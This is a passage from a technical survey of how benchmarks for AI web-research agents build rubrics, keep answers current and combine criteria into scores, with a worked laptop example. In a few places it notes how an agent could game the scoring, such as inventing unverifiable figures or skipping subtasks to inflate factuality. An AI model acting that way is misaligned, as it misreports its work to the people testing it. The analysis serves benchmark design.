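This rule gives the agent a reason to admit that it found nothing; without it, the agent could invent a number without losing points. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $u$ that no figure exists, and that its best guess would be right half the time if one does. Leaving partial credit aside, "not available" scores $u$ on average and the guess scores $0.5(1-u)$, so guessing scores higher only when $u$ is below one third.

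For ordinary cells, a value and derivation within tolerance score 1, a partly correct answer scores 0.5, and a marginally relevant attempt scores 0.25. The task score is the average over the cells. GPT-5.5 came first of nine models with 33.37 percent, but because partial credit counts towards the score, it may have got fewer than a third of the cells right. A model that made only marginally relevant attempts at ordinary cells would score 25 percent on them, well above the weakest model's overall score of 16.79 percent.

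A gold answer of "Not available" can also become outdated. A company that kept a figure private when the experts looked may publish it in its next annual report, and an agent that finds it will then score 0 for a correct number.

### Keeping the answers current

The simplest way to keep answers from going out of date is to put a date in the question, as AssistantBench does. Wong and colleagues accepted only tasks with stable answers, such as concerts in a closed period, and Lan and colleagues added timestamps to their questions. A closed period keeps the gold table valid but excludes much of what people search for, such as what a sofa costs today or whether a hotel has a room on Friday. Adding dates to those questions would not help much, because shops and hotels overwrite their old pages.

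Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. Le Fil IA's *Keenable AI publie NEEDLE en open source* (2026) describes NEEDLE, a benchmark whose software writes new queries about the news every hour, using about 124 news feeds and Google Trends. It replaces queries on finance, research, law and rare subjects every day. Agents have little chance to memorise these questions or find their answers in a published dataset. NEEDLE tests 15 search services rather than complete agents, and scores each against the pooled results of all 15. The pool leaves out any page that none of them finds, so every service can look more complete than it is. The questions also change from day to day, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether a service has improved.

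*Mind2Web 2* keeps its questions but does without a stored answer. Its 130 tasks went through three stages:

1. **Proposing.** Contributors suggested tasks from their own search needs or from ideas in the researchers' guidelines.
2. **Refining.** Trained experts worked with the contributors to revise each task or reject it, so that what remained was realistic, laborious and possible to verify.
3. **Validating.** Other experts attempted each task by hand, looking for hidden problems and checking that grading would be practical. A task needed the independent approval of at least two of them.

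Writing the tasks and their grading programs took at least 1,000 hours in total. The answers to at least 57 of the tasks clearly depend on when the agent searches.

One task is to choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The catalogue changes, so today's right answer may be impossible next month, but the conditions stay the same. The grading program extracts the products, prices and web addresses from the agent's answer and checks whether the choices meet the conditions. It also opens the cited pages to see whether they support what the agent wrote, so an agent that quotes last year's price fails if the page shows a different one. The program combines these checks in a tree of pass/fail criteria.

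Most of the systems tested did worse on the 57 tasks whose answers change over time than on the rest. The exception was OpenAI's Operator, which works directly in a web browser and did about as well on both groups. This fits the researchers' explanation that agents relying on search results often repeat outdated information, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

A grader that checks answers against their cited pages needs only one supporting page, so if one source gives a year as 2016 and another as 2017, it accepts either. The page may also change between the agent's visit and the grader's, so an answer that was right when the agent wrote it can fail later. Graders therefore need to run soon after the agent does, and repeating the grading a year later may give a different score.

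The more serious limitation is that citations cannot show whether a list is complete, even when they show that each item belongs on it. Without a gold list, a grader cannot measure recall when a task asks for every match. The furniture task avoids this problem by asking for exactly five items.

### WANDR and the maker that competes on it

*WANDR*, which the search company Perplexity released in July 2026, applies the same idea to much larger collections. In one of its 500 tasks, the agent must find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, it must supply one page that confirms the appointment and another that confirms the stock-market listing, which makes at least 140 records. Each record contains the item, a web address, excerpts from the page and the resulting answer. The median task requires 245 records.

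This benchmark has no gold list. The grader fetches each submitted page again, merges duplicate entries, and checks that the excerpts appear on the page and support every part of the claim. Recall is then measured against the number of items requested. If a task asks for 70 companies and an agent returns 50, of which 40 pass in full, its precision is $40/50 = 0.80$ and its recall is $40/70 \approx 0.57$, for an F1 of 0.67. An agent could reach perfect recall by finding the 70 easiest companies, even if another hundred qualified. Recall measures a different ability in WideSearch, where it is calculated against every row that the annotators found, including the obscure ones.

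WANDR reports a soft F1, which gives credit for partly documented items, and a hard F1, which counts only fully documented ones. Perplexity tested six commercial systems, and its own came first with a soft F1 of 0.363 and a hard F1 of 0.133. Anthropic's came second with 0.249 and 0.072. As in WideSearch, every system's recall was lower than its precision, at least on the soft measure.

These results need particular caution because Perplexity designed the benchmark, ran the comparison and won it. It also based the tasks on patterns in its own customers' requests, which it presumably builds its product to handle. The grader fetches pages through Perplexity's service, so a rival may lose credit for a correct record if that service cannot open a page that the rival's agent could read. The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines* reports that Perplexity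 claimed the lead on four of five benchmarks, with its largest margin on WANDR.

That margin may still be partly real. Perplexity's system writes short programs to run its searches, filter the results and remove duplicates, which suits a task with hundreds of similar records. Perplexity has published the tasks and the grading code, so rivals with paid access to all six systems can repeat the comparison. They could learn more by also replacing the page fetcher.

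## Turning a user's request into a rubric

A user's request rarely contains enough detail for a rubric. Benchmark designers usually rewrite it until an agent can complete it without asking clarifying questions, then list what a good answer must do.

Wang and colleagues describe each step of this work for LifeSearch, published in October 2026. Its 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria took people more than 4,500 hours, or about 22 per task.

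### From a rough request to a research task

LifeSearch began with requests written by hired crowd workers. These are closer to everyday use than a puzzle about a song's track number, although someone paid to think of a request may not want the answer as much as someone with a real problem. The requests then went through four filters:

1. A language model discarded requests that were unclear, that needed no searching, or that assumed a recent event without describing it. A question about why a company's shares have "surged recently" fails, because the answer depends on which rise the user has in mind. A request for today's technology news passes.
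2. A model sorted the remaining requests into seven domains, such as financial markets, government data and everyday facts.
3. A model deleted instructions that had nothing to do with research, such as saving a file or sending an email, and left the rest of the wording alone as far as possible.
4. Researchers chose by hand the requests that were complex, varied, clear and feasible to grade.

Experts then split each surviving request into two to four subtasks. Each subtask involved looking something up, calculating a figure, comparing things or drawing a conclusion. They added requirements to test usually two of four abilities: planning a broad search, combining sources, resolving conflicts between sources, and dealing with missing evidence. Finally, they rewrote everything as one natural request from a person in a specific situation.

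In one finished task, a user choosing between the University of Oregon and UCF asks for tuition fees and admitted students' grades and SAT scores. The user asks the agent to use official data, treat two commercial websites only as backups, and flag any conflicts or gaps. Instructions like these make the task harder to complete but easier to grade, because both the agent and the grader know what to do when sources disagree. They also make the request less typical, since few applicants would think to rank their sources.

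### Writing the criteria

The experts who refined a task also wrote its criteria, with help from finance specialists on the financial ones. They covered seven aspects of a report: following instructions, coverage, factual accuracy, evidence, reasoning, presentation, and whether the report settles the user's question. Each criterion has four labels:

- **Type:** objective, or subjective where taste is unavoidable.
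- **Status:** explicit if the request states the requirement, implicit if the request reasonably implies it.
- **Priority:** "must have" or "nice to have".
- **Weight:** a number from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, for the criterion's importance within the task.

The grader sees the priority label, but only the weight affects the score. Annotators set the two separately, so a must-have criterion can still have a low weight.

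The rules for writing criteria are meant to let a grader judge each one without searching the web. A criterion should test one thing, make sense on its own and contain the verified fact that the grader needs. For example, it should include the price of a subscription, $20 a month as of 30 June 2026, rather than only require that the price be correct. It should also include units, dates and tolerances where they matter. If the user wants about 100 words, the criterion might allow 80 to 120. About 40 percent of the criteria include a specific figure, event or document.

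A task tied to a fixed date can get harder as time passes. One task asks for a profile of a software project on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as of 20 July 2026. DeepSeek-V4 Pro attempted it a month later, when GitHub's data service returned only current figures. The agent reported this but still failed a criterion that required all information to date from 20 July or earlier. The criterion matches the request, but an agent attempting the task in 2028 will need to find an archived copy of the page.

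Some criteria break the rules. One in the university task requires the report to prefer official data, to use the two commercial sites when official data is missing, and to mark those figures "backup". A report that meets the first two requirements but labels those figures "secondary source" could fail the whole criterion. Splitting the criterion into three would show the grader which part went wrong.

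After several rounds of inspection and revision, Wang and colleagues checked the tasks with unusually low scores for flaws, which helps to catch faulty criteria. They also tightened the tasks that agents found too easy. This lowers scores by design, so the best agent's score of 63.4 percent depends partly on how hard the researchers chose to make the benchmark.

### How other benchmarks write their rubrics

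Other groups divide the work differently between people and models, and they record importance in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Who drafts the criteria | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSearch | 203 | 19.8 | Experts | 0 to 1 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 25.7 | Experts | −5 to +5 |
| DRACO | 100 | 39.3 | Experts with a language model | −500 to +20 |
| LiveResearchBench | 100 | 9 in one example | GPT-5, with human checks | All equal |

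Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, used no language models to write the tasks or rubrics. One person drafted a request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third made a final independent check. This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per task. The researchers call these people experts, meaning that they had a strong science or engineering background and knew the domain, though they did not necessarily specialize in the subject of each request.

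The rubric's weights separate mandatory criteria from optional ones. An answer that fails a criterion weighted 4 or 5 is fundamentally flawed, while meeting one weighted 1 to 3 improves an adequate answer. Negative weights on the same scale penalise faults such as false statements or digressions. The distinction between mandatory and optional criteria matters because a report that scores 60 percent might lack something essential or only polish.

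None of the three commercial products tested scored above 70 percent. Google's Gemini agent scored 67.7 percent, OpenAI's 66.4 percent and Perplexity's 56.6 percent when partly met criteria earned half credit. Their scores fell to 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7 percent when those criteria earned nothing. Roughly half of all failures were failures to meet implicit requirements or to connect information from different sources.

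For *DRACO*, Perplexity sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 whose users had reacted badly to an answer. A language model removed personal details from the requests, then added context and widened their scope. An expert drafted each rubric with a model's help, typically in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second expert reviewed it. Tasks went back for revision if Perplexity's own agent then scored above 90 percent, which happened with about 45 percent of them.

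Of DRACO's 3,934 criteria, 415 describe faults for which an answer loses points. Outside medicine, the deduction is typically 10 to 25 points. Harmful clinical guidance loses 50 points and a dangerous medical recommendation can lose 500, while no criterion adds more than 20. LifeSearch has no negative weights, so an invented claim lowers an agent's score only if it makes the report fail one of the criteria.

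Perplexity built DRACO and, as with WANDR, its own product came first. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, it scored 70.5 percent. The same model with Anthropic's search and code tools scored 59.8 percent, and Gemini's research agent scored 59.0 percent. Some of the design works against Perplexity. It chose requests that its users had complained about and made rubrics harder if its agent did well on them. But the model also added the kinds of detail that had accompanied successful answers on Perplexity's own product. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

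Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, had two commercial research agents suggest clarifying questions to find gaps in experts' draft requests. The experts used the questions to settle the scope, audience and format, and GPT-5 then wrote a checklist for each request. Annotators rated every item, and other reviewers checked their ratings and resolved disagreements.

Their guide for annotators gives three example rubric items for a request about the American electric-car market. Asking whether the report has data on the United States is a good item. Asking whether it mentions Tesla by name is valid but unnecessary if another item covers all the named companies. Asking whether it identifies every electric-car company is unacceptable, because nobody has a complete list to check against.

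Most items on these checklists require the report to provide something, such as the market size for 2024 and 2025, but don't include the correct figure. The same checklist can therefore be used whenever the test is run, but a grader who doesn't have the correct figure can pass a wrong one. GPT-5 met 83.4 percent of the checklist items across the benchmark. In a separate check of its market-analysis reports, there were nearly 44 cases per report in which a cited page did not support the claim.

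### A rubric for three laptops

As an example of how the steps fit together, a user might write: "Can you find me three laptops for college under €900? At least 16 GB of memory, no heavier than 1.4 kg, and I live in Ireland."

The request would pass LifeSearch's filters, since it is clear, requires a search and doesn't depend on an unstated event. It has three subtasks: look up what is on sale in Ireland, compare the laptops that qualify, and decide which one to recommend. An expert would notice that shops and manufacturers sometimes list different weights, and that the user hasn't said whether a used laptop would do. The expert might rewrite the request like this:

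> I'm starting college in Ireland and will carry a laptop all day. Find me three different models that I can order new today for under €900, including VAT. Each needs at least 16 GB of memory and must weigh no more than 1.4 kg, going by the manufacturer's figure. Link to a shop page for each one, and tell me which you would buy and why.

The rewritten request leads to 12 criteria.

| No. | Criterion | Status | Priority | Weight |
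|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer recommends exactly three different models. Versions that differ only in colour, memory or storage count as one model. | Explicit | Must have | 0.8 |
| 2 | Every recommended laptop costs less than €900.00 on the day of the search, including VAT but not delivery. | Explicit | Must have | 1.0 |
| 3 | Every recommended laptop has at least 16 GB of memory at that price. | Explicit | Must have | 1.0 |
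| 4 | Every recommended laptop weighs 1.40 kg or less by the manufacturer's figure, without rounding down. | Explicit | Must have | 1.0 |
| 5 | Every recommended laptop is on sale for delivery to an address in Ireland on the day of the search. | Explicit | Must have | 1.0 |
| 6 | Every recommended laptop is new, so used and refurbished ones fail. | Explicit | Must have | 0.6 |
| 7 | The answer identifies the exact version of each laptop, by model number or full specification. | Implicit | Must have | 0.6 |
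| 8 | The answer links to a shop page for each laptop. | Explicit | Must have | 0.6 |
| 9 | The answer names one of the laptops as its choice. | Explicit | Must have | 0.5 |
| 10 | The answer gives a reason for its choice that compares it with the other laptops on at least one feature. | Explicit | Must have | 0.4 |
| 11 | The answer states the price of each laptop in euros. | Implicit | Must have | 0.3 |
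| 12 | The answer gives an estimated battery life in hours for each laptop. | Implicit | Nice to have | 0.2 |

The weights add up to 8.0, and the four limits in the original message (price, memory, weight and country) account for half of that. Criterion 3 includes the words "at that price" because shops often sell one model in several versions. Without those words, an agent could combine the price of the 8 GB version with the memory of the 16 GB one. Criterion 7 helps the user order the right version.

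An answer that recommends nothing would pass the criteria that use the word "every", because it contains no laptop that breaks a limit. The grader therefore needs an extra instruction to fail such an answer on criteria 2 to 6.

### Repairing faulty criteria

A first draft of this rubric could easily contain criteria like these.

| Fault | Draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | The laptops are suitable for a student. | Ask for something a grader can find in the answer, such as the battery life in hours (criterion 12). |
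| Duplicated | The answer stays within the user's budget. | Delete it, because criterion 2 already tests the price. |
| Over-specific | The answer chooses the lightest laptop because it is the easiest to carry. | Accept any choice with a reason that compares it with the others (criterion 10). |

Two careful graders could disagree about whether a laptop is suitable for a student, but not about whether the answer gives a battery life. The duplicate criterion would change the score even if both criteria were sound. With a weight of 1.0, it would raise the total to 9.0, and one overpriced laptop would lower the agent's score by 2.0, or 22 percent of the total instead of 12.5 percent. Under the over-specific draft, an agent would lose points for choosing a slightly heavier laptop with twice the battery life.

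In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine ways a rubric can fail. Besides these three, the list includes missing criteria, criteria that test several things at once, and criteria that an agent can satisfy without doing the work. To see whether software could detect such faults, the researchers damaged 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of professional and computing tasks. A simple classifier, using measurements such as how many criteria a panel considered essential, identified eight kinds of damage 75 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, shown only the task and the rubric, was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognised 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. However, the classifier relied on the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, and someone writing a new rubric would have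 no original to compare it with.

They also tested whether weights match importance. If $n$ out of $N$ panel members call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}.$$

If all five members of a panel call the laptop's price essential, the ratio is 1. If only one calls battery life essential, the ratio is $(1-2.5)/2.5 = -0.6$. A rubric that gave battery life more weight than price would contradict the panel's ratings. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the panel rated less essential. But the panelists were invented experts played by GPT-5.5, so the mismatch may show that the model's ratings differ from the judgments of the experts who wrote the rubrics, rather than that those experts were wrong.

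Asking a model to add detail to a rubric can make an automatic grader agree less with people. Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with more definitions and examples. For Gemini's reports, this reduced agreement between the automatic grader and people from 0.760 to 0.564, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell by about as much for the other two products. Short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points out of 100. The longer versions probably changed what some criteria required, or gave graders more small details on which to fail a report.

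### Who decides what the user wanted

The laptop user never asked about battery life, but the expert inferred it from the user's plan to carry the laptop all day. Another expert might have chosen screen size or a quiet fan. Sharma and colleagues define implicit requirements as points that a well-informed person would expect, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment, even if the user doesn't ask about them. People would largely agree on that example, but many implicit criteria are less obvious.

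One LifeSearch task asks for verified literature on locating objects indoors by radio, including the classical methods. An implicit criterion requires the report to explain how three particular algorithms differ. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's report failed this criterion because it left out one of the algorithms. A specialist might regard the comparison as essential, but a researcher who mainly needed a reliable reading list might not.

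Agents may therefore fail implicit criteria so often because they overlook what users need, or because the people writing the rubrics expect things that users would not. In ResearchRubrics, most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the agents handle basic expectations but miss the finer points of professional work. The result also fits the second explanation, since rubric writers are more likely to disagree about finer points.

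Review by a second expert helps only partly. Sharma and colleagues avoided model-written drafts because reviewers tend to accept too much of what a draft contains, but this can also happen with drafts written by people. A better test would have two experts write implicit criteria separately and count how many they share. Criteria that only one expert wrote could then become optional.

The user is the best person to ask about a request, but asking is sometimes impossible. To protect privacy, no analyst at Perplexity saw the original requests behind DRACO. One request, after a model had removed personal details, asked about tax-efficient investing on an irregular freelance income. A model then rewrote it as a request from a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto who earned 95,000 Canadian dollars and had children aged 8 and 11. These details let experts write precise criteria about Canadian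 savings accounts, but a model probably supplied many of the details. *DRACO* acknowledges that adding detail can over-specify tasks and remove some natural variety from users' requests.

LiveResearchBench reduces the problem by adding users' unstated wishes to the request. If the request says that the readers are undergraduates, for example, no one has to guess how advanced the report should be. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it gives less information about whether an agent can infer such wishes itself. In a survey by Wang, Ming and colleagues, users said they valued answers that captured a question's implicit intention as well as its literal meaning.

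Models are not yet a good substitute for people in deciding what a request implies. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones. The best method, which started from general criteria written by people, recovered only 53.8 percent of the human criteria. In one example, the task was impossible as stated, and the human rubric required the answer to state this. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, so it accepted a misleading answer that the human rubric rejected.

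Example rubrics may help a model write a new one. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) gave models rubrics from related requests before asking them to write their own, and the new rubrics were closer to what people had written. For the laptop request, a model might learn from an earlier rubric for buying a phone that the exact version and price matter, but it would be less likely to learn what this particular student cares about.

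### Allowing several right answers

Dozens of laptops might meet the student's limits, so the rubric checks each recommended laptop against those limits, as Mind2Web 2 does for furniture. Wang and colleagues do the same for recommendations in LifeSearch, and they make criteria tied to a specific example optional unless the request asks for that example.

An expert can store the price of a named product in advance, but not the price of every laptop that an agent might find. Without outside evidence, a grader that cannot search can check only that the answer gives a laptop's weight as 1.3 kg, so an agent that invents the figure will pass. For the laptop rubric, the testers should save the shop's and manufacturer's pages on the day the agent runs and give them to the grader. If the agent links only to a shop, they also need to look up the manufacturer's page themselves.

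A grader without such evidence can still catch some mistakes. In one LifeSearch task, the user wanted papers on growing winter wheat in raised beds or ridges, and one criterion required every listed paper to study winter wheat. Hy4 Preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, included a paper with "spring wheat" in its title, so the grader could see the mistake. If the crop had appeared only in the text of the paper, the grader would probably have missed the mistake.

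Examples can still help a grader, as long as they don't become the only accepted answers. Sharma and colleagues told their automatic grader that the examples in a criterion were correct but incomplete, and that it should use its own judgement about others. Criterion 10 could include "for example, battery life, weight or screen quality" with the same instruction to the grader, so that an agent that compared the keyboards would still pass.

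Some questions have several answers because the sources disagree. If a shop lists a laptop at 1.38 kg and the manufacturer lists it at 1.42 kg, a rubric can accept either figure or specify which source to use. The rewritten laptop request uses the manufacturer's figure, so this laptop fails the weight requirement. If the request had not specified a source, it would be unfair for the rubric to choose one afterwards, and a better criterion would require the answer to mention both figures.

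### Requests that leave out something essential

If the student had forgotten to mention Ireland, the request would not specify which country's shops to search. The agent could ask, guess, or state an assumption and continue. LifeSearch, DRACO and LiveResearchBench avoid most such cases by discarding or completing vague requests. ResearchRubrics keeps some, and 17 of its 101 tasks leave out at least three important factors, as when someone who wants to change careers asks what to consider.

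GPT-5.6 Sol, the top agent in LifeSearch, sometimes asked for clarification even though its instructions told it not to. Nobody was there to answer, so those runs ended without a report. This was a failure to follow instructions, but outside the test, a short question about the user's country could keep the agent from searching the wrong shops.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that lets agents ask the user questions. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 deliberate ambiguities. The researchers started with multi-step questions that had one answer. At certain steps, they replaced a distinguishing clue with one that fitted several candidates, and they prepared a fact that would tell the candidates apart. A language model plays the user and reveals that fact if the agent asks about it.

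In 176 cases, a description fits more than one person or thing. Another 125 contain a factual mistake, 109 leave the date or version unclear, and 53 don't say which standard or ranking to use. Agents noticed factual mistakes more easily than most other ambiguities, probably because search results contradict them. Search results don't contradict a description that fits two people, so an agent can choose one and continue.

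The best agent, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1 percent of the tasks correctly, compared with 71.4 percent on questions without the ambiguities. It asked an average of 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although each task contains about 2.2 ambiguities. Telling agents to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6 to 33.7 percent.

Tao and colleagues compared nine models on the same 146 ambiguous steps and found that asking made a large difference. On average, agents passed 93.4 percent of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5 percent when they guessed after little searching, and 51.9 percent when they guessed after a lot of searching. If the results were independent, agents would pass three ambiguous steps in a row about 81 percent of the time by asking ($0.934^3$) and about 18 percent by guessing after little searching ($0.565^3$).

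The true benefit of asking may be smaller. The agents chose when to ask, so the steps where they asked may have differed from those where they guessed. The simulated user also had a helpful fact for every ambiguity, while a real user may not know the answer or may give up after the second question. Searching more doesn't seem to replace asking, perhaps because web pages can show that two candidates fit but not which one the user meant.

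A rubric for incomplete requests should therefore give credit for a useful question and deduct it for a needless one. DiscoBench counts a question at an unambiguous step as an error. If the laptop request did not name a country, criterion 5 could require the agent to ask where the user will buy the laptop or, if nobody can reply, to state which country it assumed. A second criterion could penalise asking how much memory the user needs, since the request already specifies it. DiscoBench covers only questions with factual answers, so it gives little guidance on matters of taste, such as whether the student would prefer a larger screen.

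## Combining criteria into one score

Once a grader has marked each criterion pass or fail, testers need a rule for combining the marks into one score. The rule can affect the score as much as the answer itself does. For example, one slightly flawed answer to the laptop request scores 92 percent, 67 percent or zero, depending on the rule.

### Weighted averages

For LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues use a weighted average:

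$$S = \frac{w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_m y_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria for the task, and $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. The mark $y_i$ is 1 if the report passes criterion $i$ and 0 if it fails. The result $S$ is the share of the task's total weight that the report earned. An agent's overall score is the plain average of $S$ over all tasks.

Every task counts equally, however many criteria it has. Suppose an agent passes all 10 criteria on one task and 10 of 40 on another, and all criteria have equal weight. The two task scores average 62.5 percent, but pooling the 50 criteria would give 40 percent.

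Weights can change a score considerably. On a task about choosing between two modes of the software tool Dify, Hy4 Preview passed 14 of 18 criteria, or 78 percent, but its weighted score was 60.38 percent because the four criteria it failed had, on average, 2.3 times the weight of those it passed. Wang and colleagues print three other graded examples, and in each the weighted score is 12 to 16 points below the share of criteria passed. Four examples are too few to show that agents generally fail the more important criteria, but if agents do, an unweighted score makes them look better than they are.

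Even with good weights, an average lets many small passes make up for one serious failure. For example, an answer that recommends a laptop €300 over budget can recover points by describing its battery life well, even though the laptop is still too expensive for the user.

### Trees with critical conditions

*Mind2Web 2* prevents such trade-offs by arranging the criteria in a tree. The leaves are pass/fail checks. Each node above them combines its children's scores, and the score of the top node, or root, is the task's score. The trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603.

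A critical node is an essential condition, and if it fails, its parent scores zero. A non-critical node earns partial credit for its parent. For a node $v$ with critical children $K(v)$ and non-critical children $N(v)$, the score $s(v)$ is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(u) < 1 \text{ for any } u \in K(v), \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u \in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)=1 \text{ and } |N(v)|>0, \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

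where $u$ stands for one child and $|N(v)|$ is the number of non-critical children. The last line covers a parent whose children are all critical and have all passed. The calculation is recursive, which means that the program applies the same rule at every level, starting just above the leaves.

The formula leaves out a rule for sequential nodes, in which each child depends on the ones before it. After the first failure in such a node, the grading program skips the remaining checks. For example, if a task asks for a certain paper and then for its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper cannot earn credit for the address.

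*Mind2Web 2* allows partial credit only for progress that is useful to the user. A product that meets four of five conditions usually earns nothing, because the user still can't buy it. The check that a cited page supports a claim must be critical wherever it is reasonable to expect a citation, so an agent that gives a correct price without a source can lose all credit for that item.

### One laptop answer under three rules

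Suppose an agent answers the laptop request with three models, one of which weighs 1.5 kg, over the 1.4 kg limit. The answer fails criterion 4 and meets the other 11.

With equal weights the answer scores 11/12, or 92 percent. The rubric's own weights give $7.0/8.0$, or 87.5 percent.

In the tree, each laptop is a non-critical child of the root, and its price, memory, weight, availability and other required details are critical. Another critical child of the root requires the three laptops to be different models. The tree leaves out the agent's final choice and the battery life. Two laptops score 1 and the heavy one scores 0, so the answer earns $(1+1+0)/3$, or 67 percent. The same answer scores 0 under full success, which requires meeting every criterion.

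Other faults separate the rules further.

| Fault in the answer | Equal weights | Rubric's weights | Tree | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop is too heavy | 92% | 87.5% | 67% | 0 |
| All three are too heavy | 92% | 87.5% | 0% | 0 |
| One is too heavy, too expensive and short of memory | 75% | 62.5% | 67% | 0 |
| No battery life given | 92% | 97.5% | 100% | 0 |

Both averages give the same score whether one laptop is too heavy or all three are, because criterion 4 covers "every recommended laptop". The tree gives a higher score when only one is too heavy, since the student still has two good options. Its score doesn't depend on how many limits a bad laptop breaks, which makes sense because breaking one is enough to rule it out. Under full success, an answer that is only missing the battery life fails, just like one with three unusable laptops. Testers can avoid this by requiring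 only the must-have criteria.

The score from a tree depends on how its designer draws it. If the agent's choice of laptop becomes a fourth non-critical child of the root, the answer with one heavy laptop rises from 67 to 75 percent. If battery life is added as a non-critical leaf under each laptop, it becomes the laptop's only source of credit, because critical children can only block credit. A laptop that met every limit would then score 0 if the agent gave no battery life. The designer therefore needs to either put optional details in their own branch or add another non-critical node for the essentials.

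A weighted average suits reports whose parts are useful separately, and it helps developers see small improvements. A tree of criteria is better for lists of products, hotels or papers, because the user can take the valid items and ignore the rest. Scoring should require every criterion to be met when someone will act on the answer without checking it, or when one mistake makes the whole answer useless.

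The scoring rules can also rank agents differently. In *Mind2Web 2*, Perplexity's research agent had a higher average tree score than Grok DeepSearch (0.42 against 0.40) but completed fewer tasks in full (15 percent against 18 percent). Both gaps are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so neither agent was clearly better.

### Penalties for false statements

Where a rubric has negative weights, as in ResearchRubrics and DRACO, a false statement can cancel credit earned elsewhere. A simple rule of this kind is

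$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r y_r - \sum_f p_f z_f}{\sum_r w_r},$$

where $w_r$ and $y_r$ are the weight and mark for each ordinary criterion, $p_f$ is the penalty for fault $f$, and $z_f$ is 1 if the answer contains that fault and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the laptop rubric deducts 1.0 for any specification that the manufacturer contradicts. An agent that recommends the heavy laptop and correctly gives its weight as 1.5 kg still scores 87.5 percent. An agent that recommends the same laptop but says it weighs 1.3 kg scores $(7.0-1.0)/8.0$, or 75 percent. Without the penalty, both would get the same score, although only the accurate answer lets the student notice the problem before ordering.

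Testers also have to decide whether to deduct points once or for every false statement. Deducting for each one puts long reports at a disadvantage, because they make more claims. Basing the deduction on the share of claims that are false avoids this, but an agent can then improve its score by adding trivial true statements. A large penalty can push the score below zero, so testers need to specify whether zero is the minimum.

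### Scores that depend on earlier criteria

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures false claims as a share, but only for the parts of a request that the agent attempted. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks and 3,546 criteria based on trending topics and comments on sites such as Weibo and Facebook. One task asks for the Chinese universities in the top 100 of the 2026 QS world rankings and an analysis of each one's strengths and weaknesses.

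The researchers divide each task into subtasks and score the response to each subtask on three dimensions. They give 0, 0.5 or 1 for instruction following (whether the response did what the subtask required) and for rationality (whether the analysis makes sense). The third dimension, factuality, is the share of the response's checkable claims that a model confirms by searching the web.

These scores form what Han and colleagues call a cascade. If $\text{ins}_k$ and $\text{fac}_k$ are the instruction-following and factuality scores for subtask $k$, and a task has $n$ subtasks, then

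$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{ins}_k, \qquad \text{Fac} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\,\text{ins}_k\,\text{fac}_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\,\text{ins}_k},$$

where $\delta_k$ is 1 if the subtask has a factuality criterion and 0 if it does not. The formula for rationality has the same form.

Suppose a response completes one subtask with 80 percent of its claims correct, half-completes another with 60 percent correct, and ignores a third subtask. Its instruction-following score is $(1+0.5+0)/3 = 0.50$. Its factuality is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6)/1.5 \approx 0.73$. If the missing subtask counted as zero, factuality would fall to 0.47, and a reader could not tell whether the agent had made false claims or skipped a subtask.

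The drawback is that an agent can raise its factuality score by skipping the subtasks it is likely to get wrong. This probably had little effect on the published results, since all 17 systems scored above 0.91 on instruction following.

The cascade also doesn't fully handle the universities example. Han and colleagues point out that an analysis of the wrong universities is worthless. But the instruction-following grader must not check whether the list is correct, so a wrong list can pass. The rationality score depends on instruction following but not on factuality, so a well-argued analysis of those universities can still earn full marks. Multiplying rationality by factuality as well would fix this, but the two scores would no longer measure separate things.

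For a single verdict on the whole response, Han and colleagues first combine the three scores for each subtask:

$$o_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ins}_k\,(\text{fac}_k + \text{rat}_k),$$

where $\text{rat}_k$ is the rationality score. They then weigh the subtasks by importance. The people who wrote each task judged how a user would rate a response that missed only that subtask. If the response would be unhelpful, the subtask is essential. If it would be deficient, the subtask is important, and if it would still be acceptable, the subtask is minor. Some minor subtasks form groups, because missing several of them together would make the response deficient.

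Let $c_0$ be the average score on the essential subtasks, and $c_1$ the average over the important subtasks and the groups of minor ones. The response then receives one of four ratings:

- **4, perfect:** every subtask has a score of 1.
- **3, acceptable:** $c_0$ is at least 0.5, $c_1$ is at least 0.7, no important subtask scores zero, and at least one grouped minor subtask scores above zero.
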